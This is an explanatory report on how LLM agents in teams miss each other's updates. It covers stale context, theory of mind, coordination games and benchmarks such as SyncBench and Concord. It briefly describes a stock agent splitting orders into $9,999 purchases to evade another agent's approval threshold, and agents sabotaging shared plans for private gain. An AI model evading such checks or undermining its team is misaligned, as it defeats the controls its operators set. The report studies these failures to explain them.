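# When AI agents miss each other's updates: failures of belief tracking in multi-agent coordination

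## What it means to miss a collaborator's update

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, chooses a series of actions, such as reading files, running commands and sending messages. It picks each action based on the results of earlier ones. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) reports that organisations have begun to move from single agents to teams of them. In a team, each agent's work depends on what the others have changed, found out or decided.

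An update is a change in the shared work, in what an agent knows, or in what it plans to do. An agent misses an update when it should take the change into account but does not. Belief tracking is keeping a current record of what each agent knows, believes and is doing.

### The date function

Suppose two coding agents, A and B, work on the software of a courier firm in Berlin. A shared function has always returned the current date and time in Berlin. At 10:00 B reads the function and starts writing a rule that uses it to give same-day collection to bookings made before 14:00. At 10:05 A changes the function to return UTC, because the firm is about to open a depot in another time zone. In summer, UTC is two hours behind Berlin time. At 10:20 B finishes its rule, which still compares the function's output with 14:00.

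Nothing crashes, since the function still returns a date and a time. A and B edited different files, so their changes merge without complaint. Version control, the software that stores and merges versions of code, can detect clashing text, but *SyncMind* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that it cannot identify code that has stopped agreeing in meaning. When a customer books at 15:30, the function returns 13:30, so the firm promises same-day collection even though the last van has already left. This now happens to bookings made during a two-hour period every afternoon.

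The update could have got lost in any of five places:

1. B's copy of the file is stale: correct when B read it, and no longer correct. B does not look again.
2. A does not track whether B knows. B announced an hour ago that it was writing the collection rule, so A could work out that B is relying on the old behaviour. It never makes the connection.
3. A does not tell B. A may even have written in its own plan that B depends on the function. It sends nothing, or it tells some other agent, or it tells B at 10:30.
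4. B reads the message and does not build on it. "The date function now returns UTC" arrives at 10:07, B replies with thanks, and the next lines of code come out as they would have without it.
5. B understands the change and continues its old plan. If someone asks B what the function returns, B answers "UTC", and may add that the rule needs a conversion. It then compares the output with 14:00 anyway.

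The customer sees the same bug in every case. Telling the cases apart requires checking the logs for whether B re-read the file, what A wrote about B, when the message was sent, and what B produced after reading it. The difference matters when choosing a fix, because a tool that keeps B's copy of the file current doesn't help if B already has the right information and ignores it.

The early part of the chain also has some redundancy, but the last step has none. B can learn of the update by rereading the file or from a message from A, so the team can still succeed if A says nothing. Once B has the information, though, only B can put it into B's code.

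### What an agent's "beliefs" consist of

Saying that B "believes" the function returns Berlin time is shorthand for saying that the text B works from contains the old version of the function and that B writes code to match. Reid and colleagues use words such as "planning" and "reasoning" for agents in a similar way. They mean that the model produces outputs that people would associate with planning if a person had produced them, without implying a human-like mechanism.

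That text is the context, meaning everything the language model receives at a given step, including its instructions, earlier messages and the results of earlier actions. The harness is the software around the model that runs its actions, returns the results and carries messages. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) describe the context before step t as a list of the prompt followed by each action and its result, in order, through step t − 1. When an action reads a file, the list gains a snapshot of the file at that moment, and the snapshot stays the same even if the file later changes.

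Suppose an agent reads a resource R at step i and gets the result o_i. Liu and colleagues call o_i stale at a later step j if it is still in the context and differs from what reading R again at step j would return. B's snapshot from 10:00 therefore becomes stale at 10:05, whatever B does next. This definition also covers harmless changes, such as A rewording a comment in a file, so they define a stale-observation failure separately. In such a failure, the agent treats the old snapshot as current evidence, and its output contradicts what a fresh read would give. In their small demonstration, a coding agent read a configuration file that set the threshold for free shipping at 100. Someone then lowered the threshold to 50 without the agent seeing the change, and the agent answered that an order of 60 did not qualify.

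A snapshot does not change unless the agent or the harness refreshes it. The agent can read the file again if something prompts it to. A harness that watches the file can mark the old copy as no longer reliable, which engineers call invalidation. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, the harness can then replace the text with the current version, attach a warning, leave the text out of later prompts, or make the agent re-read the source before it continues.

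A stale observation differs from a missing one. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) deliberately created both in simulated household tasks. They made an observation stale by replacing it with what the agent had seen one or two actions earlier, and missing by replacing it with a fixed notice that the observation was unavailable. The notice gives the agent a reason to look again, whereas a stale observation looks like any other.

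New information does not remove the old, either. *STALE* (2026), a test of whether agents recognise that their stored memories have expired, includes traces from a memory system called LightMem. One query was for neighbourhood resources in Seattle, although newer memories pointed to Austin. LightMem ranked the old Seattle memory first and the best Austin memory tenth. An agent can thus hold both the correct fact and the expired one, with nothing to determine which one it should act on.

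### Beliefs about the world and beliefs about a partner

So far the error has been B's, and it concerns the code. A can make a different kind of error, which psychology's concept of theory of mind describes. Theory of mind is the ability to attribute beliefs, knowledge and intentions to others and to reason from them. The classic test for it in children is a story about a boy called Maxi, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner published in 1983. *Why Do Children Who Solve False Belief Tasks Begin to Find True Belief Control Tasks Difficult?* gives the standard version. Maxi puts his chocolate in the blue cupboard and leaves. While he is away, his mother moves it to the green cupboard. Where will Maxi look for it when he comes back?

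The right answer is the blue cupboard, and children typically start to give it at around age four. Younger children consistently name the green one, where the chocolate is. In a control version, Maxi watches his mother move the chocolate, so the right answer becomes the green cupboard, and the younger children pass. They know where the chocolate is, but they cannot yet keep Maxi's belief about its location separate from their own. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, children worldwide go from consistently wrong to consistently correct on such tasks, typically in the preschool years.

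In the courier firm example, B is in Maxi's position and A is in the child's. A has changed the function to return UTC, which corresponds to moving the chocolate. To do well, A has to keep track of both the change and the fact that B still believes the function returns Berlin time. If A works as if B knew about the change, it makes the same mistake as the younger children.

There are two errors here, and people often confuse them. B is wrong about the world, meaning the files, the objects and the state of the job, while A is wrong about its partner, meaning what B knows, believes or plans. Either error can occur without the other. A can be entirely right about the function and still be wrong about B. If B re-reads the file at 10:10, B's belief about the world is corrected, but A may still think B is out of date and send a message about a change B has already seen.

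The difference is clearest with plans. Suppose A promised at 9:30 to fix every piece of code that calls the function, then dropped the plan at 10:15. B has the newest version of every file but still wrongly expects A to add the conversion. Re-reading the code won't correct this, because A's intention was never in the code. B can learn of the change only if A reports it or if B infers it from what A does.

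### Knowing that someone knows

Logicians have a compact notation for such statements. If p stands for "the date function returns UTC", then K_B(p) means "B knows p", and K_A(K_B(p)) means "A knows that B knows p". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives this as the usual reading of K, along with the principle that nobody can know something false. It follows that B can lose knowledge even when nothing in its context changes. B knew at 10:00 that the function returned Berlin time, but by 10:05 A had made that false, leaving B with only a stale belief.

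Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EnactToM*, a set of household tasks for teams of simulated robots, turn K into something a program can check. An agent knows a fact if it has observed the fact directly or received it in a message. Each additional K adds a level, and how many levels a job needs depends on who has to act on what:

| Statement | In words | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| p | The function returns UTC | Nobody has to know anything yet |
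| K_B(p) | B knows this | B, to write a correct collection rule |
| K_A(K_B(p)) | A knows that B knows | A, before it deletes the old Berlin-time code that B might still be calling |
| K_C(K_A(K_B(p))) | C knows that A knows that B knows | An agent C that releases the software only once A has confirmed that B is ready |

Juneja and colleagues stop at three levels, on the ground that deeper reasoning is difficult even for people.

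An acknowledgement from B, confirming that it received the update, gives A the third line of the table. Sending the update does not by itself do so, since the message may not arrive. But B cannot tell whether A received the acknowledgement, and if that mattered, A would have to acknowledge it in turn. The end point of this series is common knowledge, in which everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses (1984), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, showed that practical systems of communicating computers cannot, formally speaking, attain common knowledge. They also studied weaker forms that such systems can often reach. The courier firm does not need common knowledge, because one acknowledgement is enough for A to delete the old code safely, provided B acts on what it has acknowledged.

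The notation doesn't capture that proviso. Under the *EnactToM* test, K_B(p) becomes true when A's message reaches B, and it stays true even if B ignores the message or continues with its old plan. K represents only who has the information, so we have to look at B's code to find out whether B has used it.

### Saying and doing

Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, introduced two terms for this difference as it applies to partners. Literal theory of mind is correctly answering questions about what another agent believes or will do. Functional theory of mind is choosing one's own actions accordingly. They measure the literal kind by how far an agent's predictions of its partner differ from what the partner does, and the functional kind by the total reward the agent loses across rounds compared with the best possible response to that partner. Both terms describe behaviour,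 and neither requires the agent to contain an explicit model of anyone's mind.

*EnactToM* measures both on the same tasks. When an episode ends, each agent answers a question about another agent's beliefs, such as what state it thinks the fridge is in, and the answer counts towards the literal score. The functional score depends only on whether the team got the objects in the house into the required state. In the Berlin case, A passes the literal test if it says B thinks the function returns Berlin time. It passes the functional test if it warns B or adds the conversion to B's code itself.

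We keep two scores because models often predict a partner well and then fail to adapt to it, a pattern that the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the knowing-doing gap. The gap also includes failures that don't involve theory of mind, such as when B can state that the function returns UTC but still writes code for Berlin time. B lacks functional theory of mind only when the fact it neglects is about a partner, for example when it can state that A has dropped its promise to fix the callers but still leaves the fixing to A.

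### What does not count

A failure can look like a missed update but have a different cause. If A tells B that the function still returns Berlin time, knowing that it does not, then B has tracked A's messages correctly and the error is in what A sent. Lying is a separate problem with separate remedies, so this report sets it aside. Reid and colleagues mostly did the same in July 2025, judging that most of the risk to organisations at that time came from agents that were not capable enough rather than from agents that deceived. Silence is harder to classify, because the message logs can be identical whether A hides the change on purpose or never thinks of B.

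A conflict of goals differs from a missed update because perfect information does not resolve it. Reid and colleagues illustrate this with an invented retailer, where one agent must keep products in stock and another must keep cash from being tied up in unsold inventory. When the cash agent demands approval for any order above $10,000, the stock agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. Each agent understands well what the other is doing. In their example of a missed update, a similar firm receives a forecast of surging demand for retro games consoles. One agent orders huge quantities on the assumption that prices will hold, while another raises prices by 250%. The consoles sit in the warehouse because neither agent takes account of the other's plan, and a message between them would have helped.

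Published figures do not always separate missed updates from conflicts of goals. Half of the 300 tasks in *EnactToM* give agents private side-objectives on top of the shared goal, and the failures that Juneja and colleagues catalogue include agents that damage the shared plan for private gain. Under the definition used here, such damage is a conflict of goals, so their totals for coordination failure include somewhat more than missed updates.

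An agent can also fail through lack of skill. Suppose B reads the message but writes a conversion from UTC to Berlin time that ignores the October clock change. B received the update, so the failure is a bug rather than a missed update. To tell the two apart, an experimenter must run the same agents on the same task without the information problem. Juneja and colleagues do this by revealing every agent's private information to all the others and discarding any task on which the team still fails. When they left this check out of their task generator, 51% of the tasks were physically unsolvable even with full information.

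## How a missed update leads to a wrong joint action

An agent can make the best choice its information allows and still spoil the joint result, because the result also depends on what its partner does. A game with two agents and one message shows how this happens and how much a reply from the partner helps.

### One message, two choices

Suppose A and B are each writing half of a new booking feature for the courier firm. A's half records the time of each booking, and B's half compares that time with the depot's closing time. Until this morning, it was best for both to use Berlin time. The firm has just announced a depot in another time zone, which makes UTC the better choice, but only A has seen the announcement. If both halves use UTC, the feature works at both depots and is worth 10. If both use Berlin time, it works only in Berlin and is worth 4. If they mix the two, it is worth 0.

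A messages B about the announcement, then must write its own half before seeing B's. With probability r, B registers the message and switches to UTC. Otherwise, B keeps using Berlin time.

If A switches, the team gets 10 whenever B has switched too, so its expected payoff is 10r. If A stays, the team gets 4 whenever B has stayed, so its expected payoff is 4(1 − r). A should therefore switch if 10r > 4(1 − r), which means r > 2/7, or about 29%. Below that, A should keep using Berlin time even though it knows UTC is better.

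Even when A is right about the depot, it can misjudge B in either direction. If r is 0.2, an A that assumes B has heard will switch, for an expected payoff of 2.0 instead of the 3.2 it would get by staying. Younger children make the same mistake about Maxi. If r is 0.6, an A that assumes B has not heard will stay, for an expected payoff of 1.6 instead of the 6.0 it would get by switching.

Good judgement doesn't guarantee success either. At r = 0.6, A is right to switch, but in 40% of cases B stays with Berlin time and the team gets nothing. If the message never reached B, B is acting reasonably, because Berlin time is still the best choice given the information it has.

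Now suppose B acknowledges the message whenever it registers it, and A waits for the reply. A switches if the acknowledgement comes and stays if it doesn't, so their actions always match and the team's expected payoff is 10r + 4(1 − r). Without the acknowledgement, A's best choice yields only the larger of those two terms. The acknowledgement therefore raises the expected payoff by the smaller one, min(10r, 4(1 − r)).

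| Expected payoff | r = 0.2 | r = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| A switches | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| A stays | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| A waits for a reliable acknowledgement | 5.2 | 7.6 |
| Value of the acknowledgement | 2.0 | 1.6 |

The value peaks at about 2.9 when r = 2/7, where A has no reason to prefer either choice. It falls to zero when r is 0 or 1, because A then already knows what B will do.

Even with perfect acknowledgements, the team's expected payoff stays below 10, because an acknowledgement lets A match B's action but doesn't get B to switch. A can recover some of the difference by resending the message when B doesn't acknowledge it. At r = 0.6, if the second message has the same chance of registering as the first, B registers the news 84% of the time and the expected payoff rises from 7.6 to about 9.0. This estimate is too high if B ignored the first message for a reason that still applies.

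These figures rest on strong assumptions. They assume that A knows r, which a real agent would have to estimate. They also assume that the acknowledgement is truthful, carries no penalty, and reaches A before A writes its half, and that B doesn't try to guess what A will do. Finally, they assume that B acts on everything it registers, which is a lot to assume of a language model. If B instead acknowledged every message it registered but then switched only 20% of the time, A could expect 2.0 from switching and 3.2 from staying after an acknowledgement. A should then stay whether or not B replies, so the acknowledgement doesn't help A.

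### When acknowledgements get lost

Suppose r = 0.6 again, B acts on what it registers, and one acknowledgement in ten is lost. If A hears nothing, either B never registered the message (40% of all cases) or B registered it but the acknowledgement was lost (6%). B has therefore switched in only 13% of silent cases (6 of 46), which is below the 29% threshold, so A should stay. The team can then expect 7.0 instead of 7.6. If half of all acknowledgements were lost, A should switch whether or not it heard back, and the acknowledgement would again be worth nothing.

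A more careful B would also notice that if its acknowledgement goes missing, A will stay and B will switch alone. B should still switch if there is a 90% chance that the acknowledgement arrived. But if B insists on certainty before switching, no number of further confirmations will be enough.

Halpern and Moses analyse the classic form of this difficulty, the coordinated attack problem. Two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals can communicate only by a messenger, who may get lost or be captured, and neither will attack without being sure that the other will too. Even if the messenger gets through every time, the generals cannot agree to attack.

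To see why, suppose some exchange of messages guarantees a joint attack, and take the shortest one that does. Whoever sends the last message must attack without knowing whether it arrived. Since the generals only attack together, the other general must also attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The exchange would therefore work without its last message, which contradicts the assumption that it was the shortest. The generals also can't manage with no messages, because the second general would not know about the plan.

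In the K notation, each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge, so a reply to the acknowledgement gives only K_B(K_A(K_B(p))). Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed simultaneous attack needs common knowledge. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so no finite number of messages can produce it.

Uncertain timing causes similar trouble even if every message arrives. Halpern and Moses consider a message that takes either no time or exactly ε seconds, where the sender cannot tell which. Each further level of "the sender knows that the receiver knows" takes another ε seconds, so the two never reach common knowledge that the message was delivered. They do reach it if they share a clock and the message includes its sending time, because ε seconds after that time both can be sure it was delivered.

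These results apply to guarantees of perfectly simultaneous action. Halpern and Moses note that real generals could probably accept a weaker guarantee, and that a protocol can ensure that if one attacks, the other very probably does too. Coding agents usually need even less, because the parts they write have to fit together by release but rarely have to change at the same instant.

### When a high probability is still not enough

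Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long run of confirmations can be very different from common knowledge, even for players who want only the best expected payoff. His players face one of two coordination games, and only one player learns which.

With one change, the courier firm's numbers give a version of his game. An agent that switches alone now loses 10, while the partner that stayed gets 0. If q is the chance that its partner switches, an agent gets 10q − 10(1 − q) on average from switching and 4(1 − q) from staying, so it should switch only if q is above 7/12, or about 58%. Each message between the agents' computers has a 10% chance of failing to arrive. When A sees the announcement, its computer messages B's, and the computers then automatically confirm each other's messages until one fails to arrive. Both agents then choose whether to switch.

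1. If B has received nothing, it stays, since most likely nothing has changed.
2. Suppose A has seen the announcement but received no confirmation. Either the first message failed (10%) or it arrived and the confirmation failed (9%). There is thus a 53% chance that B heard nothing and will stay. At best, B switches with probability 47%, which is too low, so A stays.
3. Suppose B has received the message and its computer has confirmed it, but nothing has come back. By the same arithmetic, there is a 53% chance that the confirmation failed and that A is in the position described in step 2. A would then stay, so B stays too.
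4. The same reasoning applies after every further message. Fifty confirmations can arrive and both agents will still use Berlin time.

According to the abstract of *Faulty Communication*, Rubinstein's conclusion also holds when messages are timed more realistically, and when more than two players meet publicly but never all at once.

The result depends on the penalty for moving alone. Under the original payoffs, where a mismatch is worth 0, A needs only a 29% chance that B will switch. The chance here is 47%, so A can switch without waiting for confirmation. B can then switch as soon as it gets the message, and neither agent's doubt gives the other a reason to hold back.

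A measure of shared confidence helps in practice. Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, proposed common p-belief. A fact is common p-belief if every agent considers it at least p likely to be true, considers it at least p likely that all of them do so, and so on without end. Common knowledge corresponds roughly to p = 1. Instead of checking the infinite list one level at a time, it is enough to find an event that implies the fact and that everyone believes with probability at least p whenever it occurs.

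Suppose that in the game with the penalty, A's computer sends a single message and no confirmations follow. When the message arrives, B is certain that it arrived and A believes so with probability 90%, so the depot announcement is common 0.9-belief. Since 90% is above the 58% A needs to switch, A switches when it sees the announcement, B switches when it gets the message, and they coordinate nine times out of ten. With the automatic confirmations, the announcement never becomes common p-belief for any p of one half or more, because at every stage the agent waiting for a reply thinks it more likely than not that its partner did not receive its last message.

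Confirmations do harm in this game, whereas an acknowledgement was worth 1.6 or 2.0 in the first game. There, B switched as soon as it registered the message, so the acknowledgement only removed A's doubt. Here, B also holds back until it is confident about A. An acknowledgement is therefore most useful if the agents have settled in advance what B will do once it has the message.

Another remedy is to inform both agents in the same way. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) adds a mediator to Rubinstein's game and finds that the players can coordinate on the riskier, more rewarding choice if messages fail rarely enough. The acceptable failure rate depends on the payoffs. In the courier version, suppose a mediator sends each agent one message. If fewer than 5 messages in 12 fail, an agent that gets its own message can be more than 58% sure that its partner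 got one too.

### What teammates owe each other

None of these games explains why A should send the first message. *Teamwork* (Cohen and Levesque, 1991) approaches the question by contrasting ordinary traffic with a convoy. Drivers in traffic coordinate through signs and rules, but only drivers in a convoy are doing something together.

Levesque, Cohen and Nunes (1990), in *On Acting Together*, consider a convoy held together only by individual intentions. A leads and B follows until B knows the route home. If A realises that it doesn't know where B lives, it has no reason to keep leading, and nothing stops it from driving off. Even if the drivers are considerate, when B pulls over because of car trouble, A may conclude that B now knows the way and carry on. B may foresee this and be afraid to pull over.

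Their solution is a joint commitment. Two agents are jointly committed to a goal if they mutually believe that it is not yet achieved and that both want it achieved. (Mutual belief is like common knowledge, except that the belief may be false.) The commitment lasts until they mutually believe that the goal is achieved, impossible or no longer relevant. If one agent privately finds that the goal is achieved or impossible, it stops pursuing the goal but takes on the new goal of making this mutually believed. Tambe's statement of this duty in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* also covers a goal that has become irrelevant.

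Because A has a duty to tell B if it stops, B can assume that A is still doing its part until A says otherwise. Levesque and colleagues argue that B is right to keep working even if it suspects that A has stopped. B may waste some effort, but the joint work would collapse if each agent quit at the first suspicion. B's trust is misplaced, though, if A doesn't have this duty or doesn't carry it out. When A dropped its promise to fix the code that calls the date function, B took A's silence to mean that the promise still stood.

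The theory assumes that agents can always reach mutual belief eventually, but the coordinated attack problem shows that this is doubtful when messages can fail. Levesque and colleagues suggest that the agents can attach a condition to the commitment, such as an expiry date, that releases them both. In *Joint Behavior and Common Belief*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2023) question whether joint behaviour requires common belief at all. They give an example without it, and argue that a variant, action-stamped common belief, is in a sense both necessary and sufficient. As its name suggests, this variant ties beliefs to the agents' actions instead of to a single moment. That suits teams of software agents, where A may do its part on Monday and B on Tuesday.

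### Whether a message is worth sending

Agents that must establish mutual belief still have to decide when to send a message. *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem* (2011) describes an early system by Jennings in which agents report that a goal is achieved as soon as they believe it. Tambe's STEAM, a set of general teamwork rules for software agents, is more selective about when agents send messages. He built it for teams of simulated helicopters and footballers, where communicating takes time and may be risky near an enemy.

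Suppose an agent learns that a team activity has ended. Let τ be the probability that its teammates don't already know, C_mt the cost of the miscoordination that would follow if they don't, and C_c the cost of a message. Silence costs the team τ × C_mt on average, while a message costs C_c, assuming it arrives. The agent therefore sends the message if

τ × C_mt > C_c.

Helicopter pilots flying in good visibility don't announce that they have reached a waypoint, because the others can probably see that they have, and little goes wrong if they can't. They do announce enemy tanks, even though the others have probably seen those too, because the consequences are serious if they haven't.

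The agent may also be unsure whether what it has seen affects the activity. If δ is the probability that it does, and C_n is the nuisance cost of a false alarm, the condition becomes δ × τ × C_mt > C_c + (1 − δ) × C_n. When δ is low, a STEAM agent can send a milder message reporting a possible threat to the plan, which avoids the nuisance cost but is less useful.

How well the rule works depends on the accuracy of the agent's estimate of τ, which is a belief about its partners. Suppose a mismatch over the date function would cost the courier firm 10 and a message costs 1. If A thinks there is a 70% chance that B doesn't know about the change, the expected cost of silence is 7 and A sends the message. If A puts the chance at 5%, the expected cost is 0.5 and A stays silent. A follows the rule correctly in both cases, whether or not its estimate is accurate.

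STEAM uses only rough estimates such as low, medium and high, and assumes that whatever one agent can see, teammates in the same place can see too. That assumption is reasonable for helicopters flying together, but it would be a serious mistake for coding agents, since A and B may both have access to a file while only A has its current version in context.

The duty to report in a joint commitment also doesn't cover A's change to the date function. That duty concerns the status of the shared goal, and the change doesn't make the booking feature finished, impossible or irrelevant. STEAM handles such cases with dependencies that a developer declares in advance. When scouts report that they have finished scouting, the message includes the enemy's coordinates, because the others need these to choose their positions. A similar declaration at the courier firm would add "the function now returns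 UTC" to A's report that its work is done, but somebody would have to foresee that B's rule depends on the time zone.

Some updates are also never sent because the agent that would send them has failed, as when a helicopter crashes and cannot report it. STEAM agents therefore track which roles an activity needs and whether their teammates can still fill them. If the only scout is lost, the others infer that the activity cannot succeed as planned and look for a replacement.

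### What the errors look like

Reid and colleagues give the name "deficient theory of mind" to one of the six failure modes in their risk analysis: agents fail to take proper account of what other agents know, want or do, and coordination breaks down. In the finished work, a missed update usually shows up in one of four forms:

| Visible error | Example at the courier firm | Missed update |
|---|---|---|
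| Duplicated work | A and B both write a conversion from UTC to Berlin time | B has already written one |
| Gap | Nobody writes the conversion | A has dropped its promise to write it |
| Incompatible parts | A's half records UTC and B's half expects Berlin time | A has switched to UTC |
| Waiting for a partner that has moved on | B delays the release until A finishes testing | A has abandoned the tests for another job |

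Tambe's helicopter teams made similar errors in demonstrations and exercises in 1995 and 1996, before he built STEAM. At the time, they relied on coordination plans the developers had written for particular situations. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle without telling the others, so the team planned a needless detour around it. A commander broke off an engagement and flew home alone, leaving its company at the battle position.

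Several teams waited forever, for different reasons. In one case, the scout had crashed into a hillside. In another, the orders had not assigned anyone to scout. In a third, two companies were using the same radio channels, and the interference wiped out a commander's first message. An observer would have seen a group of helicopters that had stopped moving in each case, but the remedies differ: a replacement scout, a new assignment of roles, and a repeat of the lost message.

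## Working from an outdated copy of shared files

B mistakenly compares the date function's output with 14:00 because it is working from a 20-minute-old copy of a file that changed 15 minutes ago. The mistake does not come from B's beliefs about A. This kind of missed update is the easiest to study because an experimenter can check whether the agent's copy matches the file.

Guo and colleagues define the problem for any collaborator, human or AI. An agent begins a task at time T_i, and somebody makes an update U at T_j. At a later time T_k, the agent is out of sync if any of the following is true:

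1. Knowledge gap: the agent doesn't know about U.
2. State mismatch: the agent's belief about the project, B_k, differs from the project's true state, S_k.
3. Task failure: work that relies on B_k doesn't achieve its purpose in S_k.

(B_k is a belief, not agent B.) At the courier firm, all three conditions hold at 10:20, but they don't always occur together. If A had only reworded a comment, B would have a knowledge gap and a mismatch, but its collection rule would still work. If A had changed the function and then changed it back, B would have missed two updates but still have the right copy. The definition counts both cases as out of sync, since one condition is enough. Taken literally, the third condition also covers an agent that knows everything about the project but writes bad code. We are concerned here with cases where the knowledge gap causes the task failure.

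To recover, the agent has to identify the update that caused the mismatch, obtain the missing information about it, and revise its belief until B_n = S_n at some later time T_n. The belief has to match S_n, the state at the end of the recovery, because the project may change again while the agent is catching up.

### Old functions in current projects

To test recovery, Guo and colleagues built a benchmark called SyncBench from the edit histories of 21 Python projects on GitHub. They went back through a function's history until they found a version that made the project's tests fail, then put that version into the otherwise current project. The method produced 24,332 cases, of which 8,461 passed the quality filters. They evaluated 300 because running the models was expensive. In half of these, the old code is in a dependency that the tested module imports, so the agent has to trace it.

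One case comes from requests, a popular library for fetching web pages. The old version of a function accepts two arguments, while the current version accepts four. With the old version, 131 tests fail and 196 pass. The case includes the error log.

This differs from the Berlin bug in two ways. Every evaluated case begins with failing tests, whereas B's collection rule runs without errors. The outdated code is also in the project itself, so rereading the file only shows the agent the old version. The agent has to work out what changed from how the rest of the project uses the function. SyncBench therefore measures how well agents repair a mismatch more than how well they notice one. The same method can produce cases where both versions pass the tests but their outputs differ. Guo and colleagues left these out.

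Each agent had 30 turns, and in each one it could explore the project, propose a solution, or ask a question of a "know-everything" collaborator, a second language model that had the history of the update and the correct solution. A recovery succeeded only if every test result matched that of the original project.

| Model | Success alone | Success with collaborator | Found the function alone | Found the function with collaborator |
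|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.3% | 1.3% | 4.7% | 21.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2.7% | 3.3% | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 4.0% | 5.3% | 8.0% | 8.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.0% | 8.0% | 9.3% | 34.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 7.3% | 7.7% | 35.0% | 37.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 16.3% | 19.0% | 47.3% | 53.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.2% | 33.7% | 56.4% | 51.9% |

These models date from 2024, and their scores are now mainly of historical interest. Nobody appears to have published a rerun with newer models, which would probably do much better because they are much better at programming. But *AsynCodeBench* (2026), a later benchmark for coding agents that work in parallel, finds a persistent gap between how well models code alone and how well they code together. It also finds that a finished task can hide unresolved coordination failures.

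Having a collaborator raised success by at most 5.5 percentage points. The agents rarely asked it for help. Claude 3.5 Sonnet asked most often, in 4.86% of its turns, which is at most one and a half questions in a 30-turn run. Asking so few questions is not necessarily a failure, because one good question to someone who knows the solution could be enough. In a separate test, GPT-4o mini received full written instructions for each repair without having to ask. It succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 5.3% when it had to request help itself. The instructions described the solution as well as the update, so 86.3% is a generous upper bound on what help could achieve, but the result shows that the model could write most of the repairs once it knew what to write.

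With a collaborator, GPT-4o found the outdated function nearly four times as often, but its success rate only doubled, which shows that finding the update is not enough to succeed. The agents also largely ignored the cost of asking questions. When Guo and colleagues halved or doubled that cost, the share of turns used for questions changed by less than half a percentage point.

### How much of the context is out of date

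Outdated copies build up even when an agent works alone, because it changes files it has already read. *StateTape* (2026) tracks this in coding agents. The average context grew from 5,900 tokens (words or parts of words) before the first edit to 28,600 after the thirtieth. By then, about 80% of the text was useless for the next edit, and most of that was stale. When the agent made an edit, 58.5% of what the edit required was missing from the context.

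When an agent works alone, its harness can identify stale text by tracking the agent's own writes. In a team, the harness must also track the other agents' writes.

Rereading files only partly helps, because harnesses usually append each new copy to the context and keep the old one. *CORVUS* (2026) reports that 834 of one agent's 3,207 file reads (26%) were repeats, and that outdated contents misled later edits. It proposes fetching the latest version of every relevant file before each reasoning step, so that the agent doesn't have to decide when to check for changes.

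### How Concord repairs an observation

Concord, the system that Liu and colleagues built, acts only when a source changes. It relies on their definition of a stale observation, which in symbols is

stale(o_i, j) ⟺ o_i ∈ C_A^j and o_i ≠ read_j(R).

Here C_A^j is the agent's context before step j. In the free-shipping example, o_i contains the old threshold of 100, while a fresh read, read_j(R), returns 50. A program can check this definition by comparing two pieces of text because, unlike the out-of-sync definition, it doesn't refer to beliefs.

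Concord works in three steps:

1. Register the observation. When a tool result enters the context, Concord records which file and lines it came from, the version of the file, and where the text sits in the context. It keeps an index in both directions, so that it can look up every copy of a given file, including copies held by different agents.
2. Detect the change. In the version that Liu and colleagues tested, Concord watches the tool that agents use to edit files. After an edit, it compares the file's new fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, with the old one. If they differ, it looks up the affected copies. An edit to line 200 leaves a copy of lines 1 to 40 valid.
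3. Reconcile the context. Concord refreshes, annotates or suppresses the stale text, or forces a re-read, depending on the policy.

Under the tested policy, Concord replaces the old text in the prompt with the new text if the change is small. If the change is larger, it removes the old text and adds a notice that forces the agent to re-read. A change is small if the old and new passages have the same number of tokens and differ in at most two tokens or a fifth of them, whichever is greater, or if the passages' similarity is at least 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1.

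Suppose the date function is 50 tokens long and A changes only the name of the time zone. This change is well within the limit of ten, so B's copy from 10:00 would contain the new version the next time the harness called the model. But if B had already written in its plan "the function returns Berlin time, so compare with 14:00", that line would stay. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Concord does not revise summaries, plans or decisions that an agent derived from a stale observation. Replacing the function in place could even make the problem harder to spot, since B's context would then show the new function above the old plan, with no sign that the function had changed.

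### A file that changes back

Liu and colleagues tested Concord on 40 questions adapted from HotpotQA, where each question requires combining facts from several documents. They saved the documents as files and altered a fact that the answer depended on, such as a date or a name. As soon as the agent had read the altered fact, the test program restored the original. The agent's context still held the altered version, but only the original answer counted as correct.

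The experiment had five conditions. In the first, the agent got no help. In the second, it got an alert naming the modified file. In the third, it had a tool that showed the old and new text side by side (a "diff"), and it couldn't answer until it had looked at the latest diff. In the fourth, it used Concord. In the fifth, nobody changed the files, which shows how hard the questions are in themselves.

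| Condition | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Tokens, all three models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 20/40 | 15/40 | 24/40 | 1.56 million |
| Alert | 26/40 | 23/40 | 31/40 | 1.66 million |
| Required diff | 36/40 | 31/40 | 38/40 | 2.65 million |
| Concord | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 | 1.42 million |
| Files never altered | 40/40 | 40/40 | 40/40 | 0.92 million |

Across the three models, the alert eliminated about a third of the wrong answers, and the required diff eliminated about three quarters. However, the diff used 70% more tokens than no help, partly because the file could change again after the agent had looked at a diff, and the agent then had to look again before answering. GLM 5.2 had to do this in 21 of 40 tasks.

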